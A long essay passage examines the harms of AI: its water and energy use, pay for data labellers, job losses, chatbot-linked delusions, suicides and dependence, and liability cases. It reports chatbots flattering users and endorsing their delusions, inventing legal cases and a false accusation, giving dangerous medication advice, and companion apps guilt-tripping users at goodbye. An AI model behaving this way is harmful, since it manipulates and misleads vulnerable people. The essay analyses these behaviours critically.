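Google estimates that its median prompt uses 0.26 millilitres of water, about five drops. Elsworth and colleagues calculated this figure by multiplying the machines' electricity use by the average water that Google's data centres evaporate per kilowatt-hour. It leaves out the water that power stations use. In a life-cycle assessment, the French developer Mistral AI reported 45 millilitres for a 400-token answer, which is more than 170 times as much.

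Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, compares Google's 2025 water total of 10.9 billion gallons with the water used by about 40 golf courses in California's Coachella Valley. The comparison is good evidence that chatbots are not unique in using a lot of water, but it does not address local shortages, which depend on where a company takes its water. Google says that its new data centres in areas of high water stress will normally use air cooling, which tends to use more electricity.

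Local air pollution supports the objection about unfair burdens more directly. xAI installed gas turbines in Memphis, Tennessee, to power the data centre where it trained its Grok 4 model. Ostrovsky describes an analysis by University of Tennessee researchers for *TIME*, which found that nitrogen dioxide, a gas that can aggravate respiratory disease, then spiked in nearby neighbourhoods. The measurements show that residents breathed dirtier air for a product used worldwide, but not how many people became ill. The turbines reportedly lacked pollution controls, so xAI could have reduced the burden. New jobs and local taxes may benefit the city, but not necessarily the residents with asthma.

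The evidence on whether data centres raise electricity bills is mixed. Prices in several states with many data centres rose less than the national average between 2020 and 2025, perhaps because higher sales spread the grid's fixed costs over more customers. But wholesale prices in the mid-Atlantic and Midwest rose by 76% in the year to early 2026, and an independent monitor attributed up to a quarter of the rise to data centres. Some observers blame the grid operator's faulty forecasts instead. Regulators can protect households by making data centres pay for the power lines and generators they need.

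### Comparing a model with a human writer

When Hagendorff played down emissions in 2024, he cited a comparison by Bill Tomlinson and colleagues. They estimated that an American emits about 1,400 grams of carbon dioxide while writing a page, compared with about 2 grams for ChatGPT. The human figure is 48 minutes' worth of the average American's annual emissions, including those from heating, travel and food.

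A baseline that includes heating the writer's house is wrong for deciding whether to use a model, because the house still needs heating when ChatGPT writes the page. Using ChatGPT might reduce the electricity used by the writer's computer. Tomlinson and colleagues put the carbon emissions from that electricity at 27 grams for a laptop, which is still more than their figure for ChatGPT.

An AI agent might not use less electricity than a person doing the same task on a laptop. A task that takes an agent 150 Wh uses as much electricity as a 75-watt laptop does in two hours. The agent saves electricity only if the person would have needed more than two hours and then switches the laptop off instead of starting something else. Comparing a chatbot with a person writing a page is also valid only if someone would have written the page anyway, but people ask chatbots for many texts that nobody would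 otherwise have written.

### The people who label the text

Developers also depend on people who write, rate and filter text. Unlike most people whose writing is used for training, these workers agreed to contribute, so their complaints concern pay and conditions. In January 2023 *TIME* reported that OpenAI had hired Sama, an outsourcing company, to have Kenyan workers label descriptions of child sexual abuse, torture and suicide, which would be used to train a filter to recognise such text. OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour, and the workers took home roughly $1.32 to $2. Sama said that its fee also covered other costs. Some workers said they had to label 150 to 250 passages per nine-hour shift, while Sama put the number at 70. All four workers *TIME* interviewed said the job had scarred them mentally.

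Medical evidence has come from a related group, people who moderated Facebook posts. A doctor diagnosed post-traumatic stress disorder in more than 140 of them in a lawsuit in Nairobi against Meta and Sama. Their work was not for LLMs, and people who sue are more likely to be ill than colleagues who don't. The diagnoses make the labellers' accounts more credible but can't show how common such harm is among labellers.

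In the United States, contractors sued Scale AI, a data company, in January 2025, alleging psychological harm from disturbing prompts. Later that year the Communications Workers of America, a trade union, and the advocacy group TechEquity published a survey of 160 American data workers. Their median pay was $15 an hour, and a quarter relied on public assistance. By contrast, Mercor, which recruits doctors, lawyers and other specialists to produce training material, said in October 2025 that its contractors earned over $85 an hour on average.

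None of these sources is representative. *TIME* investigated one project with about three dozen workers, a union's survey may attract people with grievances, and a company can choose which average to publish. Researchers can't easily draw a representative sample because no public register lists the people who do this work.

The moral charge is exploitation, which means taking unfair advantage of someone's weak position, and can happen even when both sides agree and benefit. A common reply is that the workers chose these jobs over the alternatives, and that the pay was close to Nairobi's minimum wage for a receptionist, about $1.52 an hour. In 2022, Sama ended the project early, and some workers lost their jobs while others moved to lower-paid projects.

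This reply is a good reason not to withdraw the work, but it doesn't show that the terms were fair. *TIME* put the contracts at about $200,000, which would buy 16,000 hours of work at $12.50 an hour. Paying workers another $2 an hour would have at least doubled their pay and cost about $32,000. Better pay would not excuse an employer that left workers without adequate psychological care.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

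Economists call an occupation "exposed" if AI can do many of its tasks, such as those in software development and customer service. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, studied records from ADP, the largest American payroll software provider. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in exposed occupations fell by 16% relative to less exposed ones, after the researchers adjusted for changes affecting whole firms. Employment among experienced workers stayed stable.

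*No Widespread Displacement* (Smith, 2026) describes an August 2026 revision that put the gap at 19%. This figure compares young people's employment in exposed and unexposed occupations, so it doesn't mean that a fifth of young workers lost their jobs. Suppose each group of occupations employed 100 young people in 2022. The gap would be 19% if exposed employment fell to 81 while unexposed employment stayed at 100, or if exposed employment stayed at 100 while unexposed employment grew to about 123.

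*年轻人的困境，不只是“更难找工作”* (冷眸, 2026), an article on the Chinese website Huxiu, reports that the revision also gives reasons for caution. The gap shrinks when the researchers account for education, and part of it appeared before generative AI was widely used. It is also larger in ADP's records than in some national surveys. The researchers describe the relationship as a pattern, not proof of cause.

*Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a working paper from the US Census Bureau, found something similar among new graduates. Employment among those from the most exposed subjects initially fell by 5 percentage points, and their earnings fell by 13%, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors. But *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment in summer 2026, even after including people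 who said they wanted a job but aren't usually counted as unemployed.

Both findings may be right. A computing graduate who takes a job in a café counts as employed, so the unemployment rate does not show that they are working outside their field. Losses in a few subjects also may not show up in an average for all graduates.

Kentucky Chamber's *New Report Examines How AI Is Reshaping Entry-Level Hiring* (2026) describes a survey of nearly 1,500 executives and recruitment leaders. Among employers that had at least explored using AI, 46% said their entry-level hiring rose in 2025 and 13% said it fell. These percentages count employers, not jobs, so one bank that cuts a thousand jobs could outweigh hundreds of small firms that each add one.

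### Layoffs and missing jobs

Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. That is about 5,000 a month, while American employers lay off well over a million people in an ordinary month. The count leaves out jobs that companies stopped filling. It may also include layoffs with other causes, because investors probably prefer AI to falling sales as an explanation.

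Announcements of such layoffs fell from a record 38,579 in May 2026 to 1,265 in October, according to a separate count by the firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas. *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman expects more layoffs later. The bank also estimates that construction work linked to data centres is 319,000 jobs above its normal trend. These jobs end when the buildings are finished, and few of them would suit a graphic designer who has been laid off.

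A much larger number comes from a November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, described in Irwin and Brown (2026), *1m+ missing jobs*. The United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its earlier growth would predict. The researchers extended the trend from 2005 to 2019 to the present, which gave about 33.4 million jobs, and subtracted the actual 31.9 million. They say most of the gap comes from hires that companies never made.

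That subtraction captures the effect of everything that has changed since 2019, including AI. The researchers mention two other possible causes, higher interest rates and cuts by companies that hired too many people during the pandemic. The timing also raises doubt, because Burning Glass Institute's *Axios Macro* (2026) dates the losses in the main white-collar industries to late 2022, when ChatGPT had only just appeared and few companies used it. Something else probably started the decline, though AI may have prolonged it. The trend line is also a guess, since growth might have slowed anyway.

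Comparing jobs within the same firm gives better evidence of cause, because high interest rates affect the whole firm. Brynjolfsson and colleagues' adjustment does roughly this. The adjustment can't rule out a cause specific to exposed jobs, such as earlier over-hiring of programmers, but their result held when they excluded technology firms.

Comparisons between industries are weaker evidence, because industries that adopt AI quickly may differ in other ways, such as how many people they hired during the pandemic. According to the Goldman analysis that Lichtenberg describes, payrolls outside manufacturing have tended to grow more slowly in industries that use more AI. The bank thinks AI is holding down employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and some technology jobs.

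### Who gains, and what displaced workers can claim

Even if AI caused all these job losses, the objection holds only if someone owes the displaced workers help. Societies have rarely compensated people whose jobs a new technology replaced, and customers have often gained from lower prices. But a few people then bear most of the harm while many others benefit. Goldman Sachs finds that displaced workers aged 35 and over are hit hardest and take about five weeks longer to find a job (reported in Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*). An employer that saves $50,000 a year by replacing someone can afford to pay for that person's retraining.

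Graduates who were never hired have no former employer to turn to, so any duty to help them falls on the government. Irwin and Brown describe a proposal by Gene Sperling, a former economic adviser to three US presidents. He would use revenue from AI's productivity gains to create jobs in care, education and public services, instead of relying on cash payments.

Studies disagree about whether AI has affected workers' pay or their employment. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a paper from the investment firm Apollo, compared 321 occupations. Real wage growth declined by 6.7% in those with the most AI use, with no detectable effect on employment. The lowest-paid quarter did worse than average, while top earners showed no significant effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues instead found changes in employment and little change in pay. Neither result suggests that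 workers in exposed jobs are getting much of the benefit, though the customer support study showed that AI can raise the productivity of less skilled workers most.

The evidence of concentration is clearer for control of the technology than for income. According to the IEA, five technology companies now invest more than the world does in oil and gas production. This supports Bowman's objection about corporate power, even if wages recover.

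Free access spreads some of the benefits of AI to users. By Ostrovsky's account, over 90% of Americans who use AI rely on free chatbots. But a translator who has lost her income gets the same free chatbot as the manager who cut her job, so free access doesn't compensate her for being harmed so much more.

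## Case reports and usage records: attachment, delusion and suicide

People who are lonely, frightened or ill can also talk to free chatbots at any hour, for as long as they want. Critics object that chatbots encourage these people to become attached, and sometimes worsen their delusions or suicidal thoughts. The moral premise is that a company owes care to vulnerable people who use its product, especially once it knows they are using it. The factual premise, that the conversations cause or worsen the harm, is much harder to establish.

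Attachment to a chatbot becomes a problem when it turns into emotional dependence, which means that it displaces other relationships or causes distress when use stops. A widower who chats to an app in the evening and still sees his friends may simply be enjoying himself. *Irresponsible Counselors* raises a further objection to "advisory intimacy without a subject", where users feel understood by a counsellor although nobody is accountable for the advice. But the absence of a person is also part of the appeal, because people fear embarrassment less when they confide in a machine.

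### What clinicians have reported

Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality, often through delusions, which are false beliefs held despite clear evidence against them. In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched the notes of 215,712 people who had received mental health care at a Tennessee medical centre since December 2022. They found 28 patients (0.013%) whose notes described chatbot use that made psychosis worse.

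In 18 of the 28 cases, the chatbot seemed to amplify the patient's existing symptoms. It had become the subject of the delusion in six cases, and seemed to set off symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three. Seventeen patients were having their first psychotic episode, though most of the 28 had received psychiatric treatment before.

The true number is probably higher, because the search could find only patients whose clinicians had written about AI in their notes. Clinicians recorded 24 of the 28 cases after the May 2024 release of GPT-4o, a model known for sycophancy. That timing is weak evidence against the model, since many more people were using ChatGPT by then and clinicians had more reason to ask about it.

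*Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* (Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues, 2026) describes a Danish review of psychiatric notes that found 38 patients harmed by chatbot use, most often through delusions, suicidal thoughts or self-harm. It also describes a 26-year-old American woman who came to believe she could communicate with her dead brother. In her chat logs, the chatbot encouraged this belief and told her she was not crazy. She had been sleeping badly and taking prescribed stimulants.

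Other case reports also involve possible causes besides the chatbot. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties whose chatbot supported his delusions and contradicted medical advice. His doctors attributed his illness to substance use. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl who had exchanged thousands of messages over three months with a chatbot whose replies suggested that she had supernatural powers. She arrived at hospital with a mild fever after a week of total insomnia, so doctors also had to look for a physical cause.

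Reviews of this subject cover fewer patients than they appear to. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* (Chung, Bernier and Hudon, 2026) found 71 news articles about 36 cases. Its percentages count articles, so a death covered by five newspapers counts five times. Of the 61 articles with usable information about their evidence, 34 relied mainly on chat logs or screenshots and only one on police or medical documents. *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Tong, Gong and Yao, 2026) drew on media accounts, court documents and one published collection of cases. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* has a table of numbered "cases" that includes an expert's letter (number 21) and another review (number 22).

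### How a chatbot could make an illness worse

Olisaeloka and colleagues propose a cycle that runs roughly as follows:

1. Someone uses a chatbot for an ordinary task, finds it helpful and comes to trust it.
2. Loneliness or stress leads them to discuss personal or philosophical matters, often late at night, because the chatbot is always available.
3. They mention an unusual idea. The model agrees with it and may add invented facts in support.
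4. They become more convinced, sleep less and see fewer people who might disagree, which leaves them relying more on the chatbot.

One man with no previous psychiatric diagnosis began by using ChatGPT for his son's assignment. Within three weeks he was convinced that he had invented a groundbreaking mathematical formula, and he had stopped sleeping and eating properly.

Novelli, Shergill and Teixeira (2026), in *Tool or Companion*, trace the problem to training that rewards replies people find warm and empathic. Experiments on sycophancy give some support to the third step in the cycle, since flattery made healthy people more confident that they had been right in a quarrel. But overconfidence about a quarrel is far from a delusion, and no study has followed people through the whole cycle.

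The illness may also come before the heavy chatbot use. Insomnia and withdrawal from friends are common early signs of psychosis, and a person who is sleepless, isolated and preoccupied with a new theory may spend more time talking to a chatbot. Olisaeloka and colleagues accept this possibility and add that heavy use could then make the illness worse.

*It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* argues that users drift into delusion or suicidal crisis over days or weeks, with no single tipping point. OpenAI also acknowledges that signs of risk can be spread across many messages in an otherwise ordinary conversation. If harm builds up this way, safety tests that score one reply at a time will miss it.

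### OpenAI's figures on users in crisis

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates the share of users who show signs of trouble in a given week. The last column below applies those estimates to the 900 million weekly users reported in OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026).

| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Number among 900 million |
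|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 630,000 |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.35 million |
| Possibly heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.35 million |

The company wrote detailed descriptions of such conversations, asked outside clinicians to review them, and used software to flag matches. Some users appear in more than one row.

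Software that looks for something rare will raise many false alarms. Suppose that 700 users in a million show signs of psychosis, and that the software catches 90% of them and wrongly flags one in a thousand of everyone else. It will flag 630 people correctly and 999 wrongly. OpenAI warns of this problem but does not publish its own error rates, so the true shares of users could be well above or below its estimates.

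The 0.013% that Bergson and colleagues report is not comparable with OpenAI's figures, although the researchers suggest that they agree. The 0.013% is the share of patients with a documented case over more than three years, while OpenAI's figures are for the share of users with possible signs in one week.

The shares also don't show that ChatGPT harmed anyone, because people write about their distress in whatever they use, including search engines and diaries. An increase after a change to the model would be more informative, but OpenAI's February 2026 update gives no new shares for comparison.

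### Trials on loneliness and attachment

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published a two-part study in March 2025. *Investigating affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) reports the first part, in which researchers used software to look for emotional cues in over 4 million conversations and surveyed over 4,000 users. Most conversations contained no such cues, and a small number of users produced a disproportionate share of the cues. Very heavy users reported more signs of dependence.

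*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the second part, a four-week trial with 981 adults. The researchers randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. The joint summary, OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), reports that personal conversations were associated with more loneliness but, at moderate levels of use, less emotional dependence. The engaging voice did no more harm than the neutral voice or text.

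In the trial, people who used ChatGPT for longer each day did worse, but they chose how long to talk, so this doesn't show that the longer use was the reason. Everyone in the trial had a chatbot, so it could not show whether they would have been better off without one.

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, and blocked more than thirty such services. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the one-day group, about enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile to the 46th. The two-week group also met more people in person, but their mood did not measurably change.

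Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, and some said they had asked friends or colleagues questions they would normally have asked ChatGPT. This suggests that a chatbot can displace human contact even when users aren't emotionally attached to it. But participants knew which group they were in, and those who gave up AI may have made more effort to see people to compensate. The trial also accepted only people willing to go without AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded the most dependent users.

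The model's own warmth has a clearer effect. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, altered a model's internal workings to make five versions, from cold and formal to very friendly. They had 2,028 British adults each talk to one version every weekday for four weeks. The friendlier versions left people about six points sadder on a 100-point scale when conversations ended, and more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. Attachment peaked at moderate friendliness, and models released in 2025 were typically not far below that level.

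Some participants liked the model less as the weeks passed but became sadder to leave it, a pattern that resembles dependence. This pattern was about four percentage points more common among people given a friendly version than among those given a cold one. The friendly versions had no detectable effect on loneliness, depression or general wellbeing. A month may be too short for harm to appear, but people who became more attached got no lasting benefit either.

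Some studies do find benefits. *CoMPASS* (2026), a paper on testing how chatbots respond to attached users, cites two in which chatbots reduced loneliness about as much as human contact did. But in UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), 296 new university students spent two weeks texting another student, talking to a supportive chatbot or writing one sentence a day in a journal. The chatbot eased negative mood, but only texting another student reduced loneliness. The researchers point out that students have plenty of people to meet and that a chatbot might do more for isolated elderly people.

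*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) found that using a companion chatbot for 21 days had no significant effect on people's social health or relationships. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes such a trial, with 183 people, in which the comparison group played word games. Four weeks after the trial ended, the games had proved more habit-forming than the chatbot.

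These trials suggest that a few weeks of chatbot use has little effect on the average person's loneliness, but they provide almost no evidence about rare crises. If a chatbot caused a breakdown in one user in 10,000 each month, a month-long trial of 2,000 people would probably contain no cases, and researchers monitoring participants' welfare would try to intervene before one developed.

### How questionnaires measure dependence

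In the LLM-D12 questionnaire, people rate twelve statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree). Six concern reliance on a model for tasks and decisions, such as "Without it, I feel less confident when making decisions". The other six concern attachment, such as "I interact with it as if it were a genuine companion". Adding up the ratings in each half gives two scores between 6 and 36. An accountant who uses a model all day but feels nothing for it might score 30 for reliance and 8 for attachment, while a lonely teenager might score 12 and 33. Several older questionnaires combine such answers into one score, which would hide this difference.

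In *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency Scale* (2026), Tran, El-Haj and colleagues gave the questionnaire to 386 people in Spain. People who agreed with one statement about attachment tended to agree with the others, and the same was true of the statements about tasks. These results show that the questionnaire measures two fairly consistent things, but not that a high score is harmful. They also don't show how common dependence is, because the researchers excluded people who neither used a model regularly nor felt they relied on one.

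Self-reports also miss what people don't notice or won't admit. Someone who believes a chatbot has revealed a secret mission is unlikely to describe this as a problem. People misjudge even simple facts about their use. Two weeks after Zhao and colleagues' trial, the group that had given up AI for longer reported using it less than the other group did, but usage records from the 326 people who shared them showed no significant difference.

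Researchers can check questionnaire answers against behaviour. At the end of their trial, Kirk and colleagues offered people extra time to say goodbye to the model, and 44% took it. Those people had also reported much more sadness at parting than the others, which suggests that the questionnaire was measuring something real. But people may say goodbye out of politeness, and neither measure shows whether someone has stopped seeing friends, so researchers would need to ask the friends as well.

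### Why the number of deaths does not show an effect

About nine people in every 100,000 die by suicide each year worldwide. If a billion people use chatbots and die at that rate, the number of deaths among them each year is:

1,000,000,000 × 9/100,000 = 90,000

That is about 250 a day, which is what we would expect if chatbots had no effect. The actual figure depends on users' ages and countries, but it would still be in the tens of thousands. Many of these people will have used a chatbot in their last week, and some will have written to it about their despair. Reporters could therefore find many harrowing transcripts even if chatbots had never contributed to a death.

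The 36 cases that Chung and colleagues found, not all of them deaths, are a tiny number beside 90,000 suicides a year, but that doesn't show that chatbots are harmless. If chatbots raised or lowered the suicide rate by 1%, there would be 900 more or fewer deaths each year, and we couldn't tell which from news reports. Those reports are also one-sided, because a family may discover a harmful conversation after a death, while someone who decided to live after talking to a chatbot rarely makes the news. The same problem affects reports of psychosis, which often begins in early adulthood, when chatbot use is common.

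A transcript can be strong evidence about a single conversation. If someone described a plan to die and the chatbot encouraged it, or advised them to hide it from their family, the reply was a serious failure, whatever effect chatbots have on average. The transcript can't show that the person would have lived if the chatbot had replied better, which families who bring wrongful-death suits also have to argue.

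### Studies that could show cause

Researchers could test whether a safeguard prevents crises, though they can't deliberately cause one. Companies often release changes to some users before others, and they could choose the first group at random. Suppose a company has a new safeguard for long conversations and does not yet know whether it helps. It could ask users for permission to link their accounts to health records, give the safeguard to a random half of those who agreed, and let independent researchers compare hospital admissions and deaths in the two groups.

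Such a trial would need about 17 million people in each group for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the suicide rate from 9 to 8.1 per 100,000. Only a few companies have that many users. Emergency admissions are more common than deaths, so a trial that counted them could be smaller.

This design would show whether a safer chatbot prevents harm, which is what a company most needs to know, but not whether people would be better off with no chatbot at all. For delusions, the most useful study would follow people at high risk of psychosis and record their conversations and symptoms from before they fell ill. Bergson and colleagues call for prospective studies of this kind that include chat logs. Such studies could show whether intense use or the delusion usually comes first, though something else, such as lack of sleep, might still cause both.

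### What companies owe users in the meantime

A company's duty to someone who tells its chatbot about a plan to die depends on what the company knows and what it could reasonably do, whatever effect chatbots have on the national suicide rate. Similarly, the owner of a swimming pool has to employ lifeguards and cannot ignore a drowning child, even if swimming lengthens lives on average.

OpenAI knows that more than a million people a week may be in this position, and it has admitted that its systems at times "did not behave as intended in sensitive situations". In October 2025 it estimated that an update to GPT-5 had cut unsatisfactory replies about suicide by 65% compared with the version released that August. The company judged the replies by its own definitions, and clinicians agreed with one another on only 71–77% of those they rated. But if the estimate is even roughly right, many of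 the earlier failures were avoidable.

Some duties are easy to meet. A chatbot should not endorse a delusion or discourage someone from seeking help, and developers should test this in conversations that last for weeks. Olisaeloka and colleagues also recommend prompts to take a break or sleep, quick access to human help, and a system for reporting harm like those used for medicines. Companies should also stop deliberately making it hard for users to end a conversation, and this objection does not depend on evidence about suicide. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* describes an audit of six companion apps in which five responded to a user's goodbye with emotional manipulation, such as appeals to guilt.

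Other safeguards, such as alerting someone when a user is suicidal, have drawbacks. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes how Sophie Rottenberg, 29, confided her suicidal thoughts to the chatbot but not to her therapist, parents or best friend. An alert might have brought help. But some people confide in a chatbot because it will not tell anyone, and if they expected an alert they might confide in nobody. OpenAI's plan to let adults name a trusted contact whom it may notify lets users decide whether anyone can be told, but it won't help people who never name one. The case for alerting someone without the user's agreement is stronger for children, and OpenAI already sends safety notifications to parents who have set up parental controls.

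If a company won't let independent researchers study its records, even when users consent and their privacy is protected, it can't fairly defend itself by saying that nobody has proved its product does harm.

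## Court and regulatory records: who has been held responsible

Courts can order companies to hand over records that researchers can't obtain. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI because she feared that her ex-boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. OpenAI said it had suspended his account when it first learned of the situation, but her lawyer said the company had refused to act for months. According to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*, the judge kept the account blocked and ordered OpenAI to give her lawyers his chat logs. The logs could help show what OpenAI had reason to know, which matters in deciding whether it is to blame.

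A court mainly decides whether someone is liable, meaning that the law requires them to pay compensation or put something right. Whether they deserve blame is a separate question, but liability rulings do show whether anyone has been held legally responsible when a model's output did harm.

### A company and its chatbot

Jake Moffatt went to Air Canada's website on 11 November 2022, the day their grandmother died, to book a flight to Toronto. The site's chatbot wrote that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Another page on the site gave the airline's real policy, which did not allow claims after travel. Moffatt paid full price, applied for the discount six days later and never got it.

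In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, heard by a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot had written. Rivers (2024), who decided the case, wrote that the airline was in effect treating the chatbot as "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called this "a remarkable submission". He held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and ordered it to pay C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees, for a total of C$812.02.

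Moffatt's claim was for negligent misrepresentation, so they had to show that the airline owed them a duty of care, that it carelessly gave misleading information, and that they reasonably relied on it and lost money. Rivers found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care, but he had little evidence of what care it had taken because the airline hadn't told him how the chatbot worked. A company that could show it had tested its chatbot thoroughly might have won. The decision doesn't settle the hardest version of the ibuprofen case, in which the pharmacy took every sensible precaution.

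The law firm McMillan points out in *A Word of Caution* that the decision leaves unclear whether the chatbot used AI. The chatbot probably wasn't an LLM like today's, since Moffatt used it before ChatGPT's release. Rivers's reasoning would cover an LLM too, because he thought it made no difference whether the information came from a chatbot or an ordinary web page. However, other courts don't have to follow a small-claims tribunal's decision.

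### Lawyers who cite invented cases

Among users of language models, courts have been quickest to hold lawyers responsible. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a court filing that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. He punished them largely because they stood by the cases after the court questioned whether the cases existed. He saw nothing wrong with using a reliable AI tool for help.

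Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database of similar decisions. It listed 149 cases in June 2025 and 690 that December, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They're Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). The legal software company Vaquill (2026) reports that it listed 2,184 by 10 October 2026, including 1,492 in the United States. The database grew by about three cases a day in the second half of 2025 and about five a day after that.

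Not all of the cases in Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* led to sanctions, and many of the people involved had no lawyer. The database generally includes a case only if the court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, and such a case can end in a warning. The total also leaves out fake citations that nobody noticed. Nobody knows how many filings are AI-assisted, so the total can't show what share of them contain fake citations.

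Holding lawyers responsible is easy to justify because they have a professional duty to check what they file and can look up a case in a few minutes. The customer who asked about ibuprofen had no such duty and no easy way to check the answer, so the decisions about lawyers are a poor guide to ordinary users' responsibilities.

### A false accusation against a radio host

In 2023 ChatGPT wrote, in reply to a journalist, that a lawsuit accused the American radio host Mark Walters of embezzling money from a gun-rights group. The lawsuit was real but had nothing to do with him. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation, and in May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for the company without a trial. The judge found that the journalist had seen warnings about errors and had not believed the accusation. She also found that Walters had not shown that OpenAI was careless or that he had suffered any loss.

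In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a model produced a false accusation against Walters and nobody was liable, but the case is weak evidence of a responsibility gap because the accusation did little harm. If an employer had believed it and dismissed Walters, he would still have had to prove that OpenAI was at fault. A developer that warns its users and works to reduce errors might therefore escape liability even when someone loses a job.

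### The wrongful-death suits

Families who blame chatbots for a death have mostly avoided this problem by treating the chatbot as a defective product. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, whose app lets people talk to invented characters, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. The company argued that the chatbot's words were protected speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to accept that argument at that stage and let most of the case proceed. She also let Garcia treat the app as a product for claims about its design, which was important because, as Futurism explains, product liability law does not apply to services.

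The ruling did not decide whether the app had contributed to the boy's death. In January 2026 Character Technologies and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle with her and several other families. Tech Justice Law, a group that represents Garcia, still listed the case as active in February.

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. Their complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI* makes several kinds of claim, which differ in whether the company must have been careless:

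| Claim | What the family must show, in outline | Must OpenAI have been careless? |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability for design | ChatGPT's design was unsafe and contributed to the death | No |
| Strict liability for warnings | OpenAI did not warn of a danger that experts knew about or could have discovered | No |
| Negligence | OpenAI did not take reasonable care over the design or the warnings | Yes |
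| Unfair competition | OpenAI used an unlawful, unfair or deceptive business practice | No |

The complaint also includes wrongful-death and survival claims, which let relatives seek compensation for their own loss and for what Adam suffered.

The Raines rely on a strict liability test under which a design can be defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). A jury applying this test would not need to ask whether any engineer could have predicted a particular reply. The test therefore removes the main obstacle in Matthias's argument, that nobody can foresee what a learning machine will do.

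OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death and argues that he broke its terms of use. According to ThePrint, the family's lawyer replied that Adam had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act". The terms-of-use defence is morally weak because a company that knows teenagers confide in its product should expect some of them to break the rules, and a distressed 16-year-old is less able to protect himself than the company is to protect him.

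In February 2026 a judge grouped *Raine* with 11 other suits and paused them until a single judge could take charge, according to San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The families' lawyers object to design features such as flattery, human-like mannerisms and a memory that stores intimate details. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) reports that five of the eight suits in their original request concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48. The cases were still undecided on 1 December 2026, when KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* reported that families were waiting to learn whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible.

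To win, a family has to persuade a jury that the chatbot more likely than not contributed to one person's death. A jury can decide this from that person's transcript and medical history, even though research has not established whether chatbots raise the suicide rate. Such a verdict would provide little evidence about how chatbots affect other users.

A woman is also suing OpenAI over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged it. The company replied that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The strength of that defense depends on what the gunman wrote to ChatGPT and whether OpenAI's systems flagged it.

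Parents allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for their daughter, who had epilepsy, to reduce the medication keeping her alive. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that they accuse OpenAI of effectively practising medicine without a licence. If a court accepted that theory, OpenAI could not defend such advice merely by showing that it had built ChatGPT as carefully as other developers build their chatbots.

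### A breach that nobody intended

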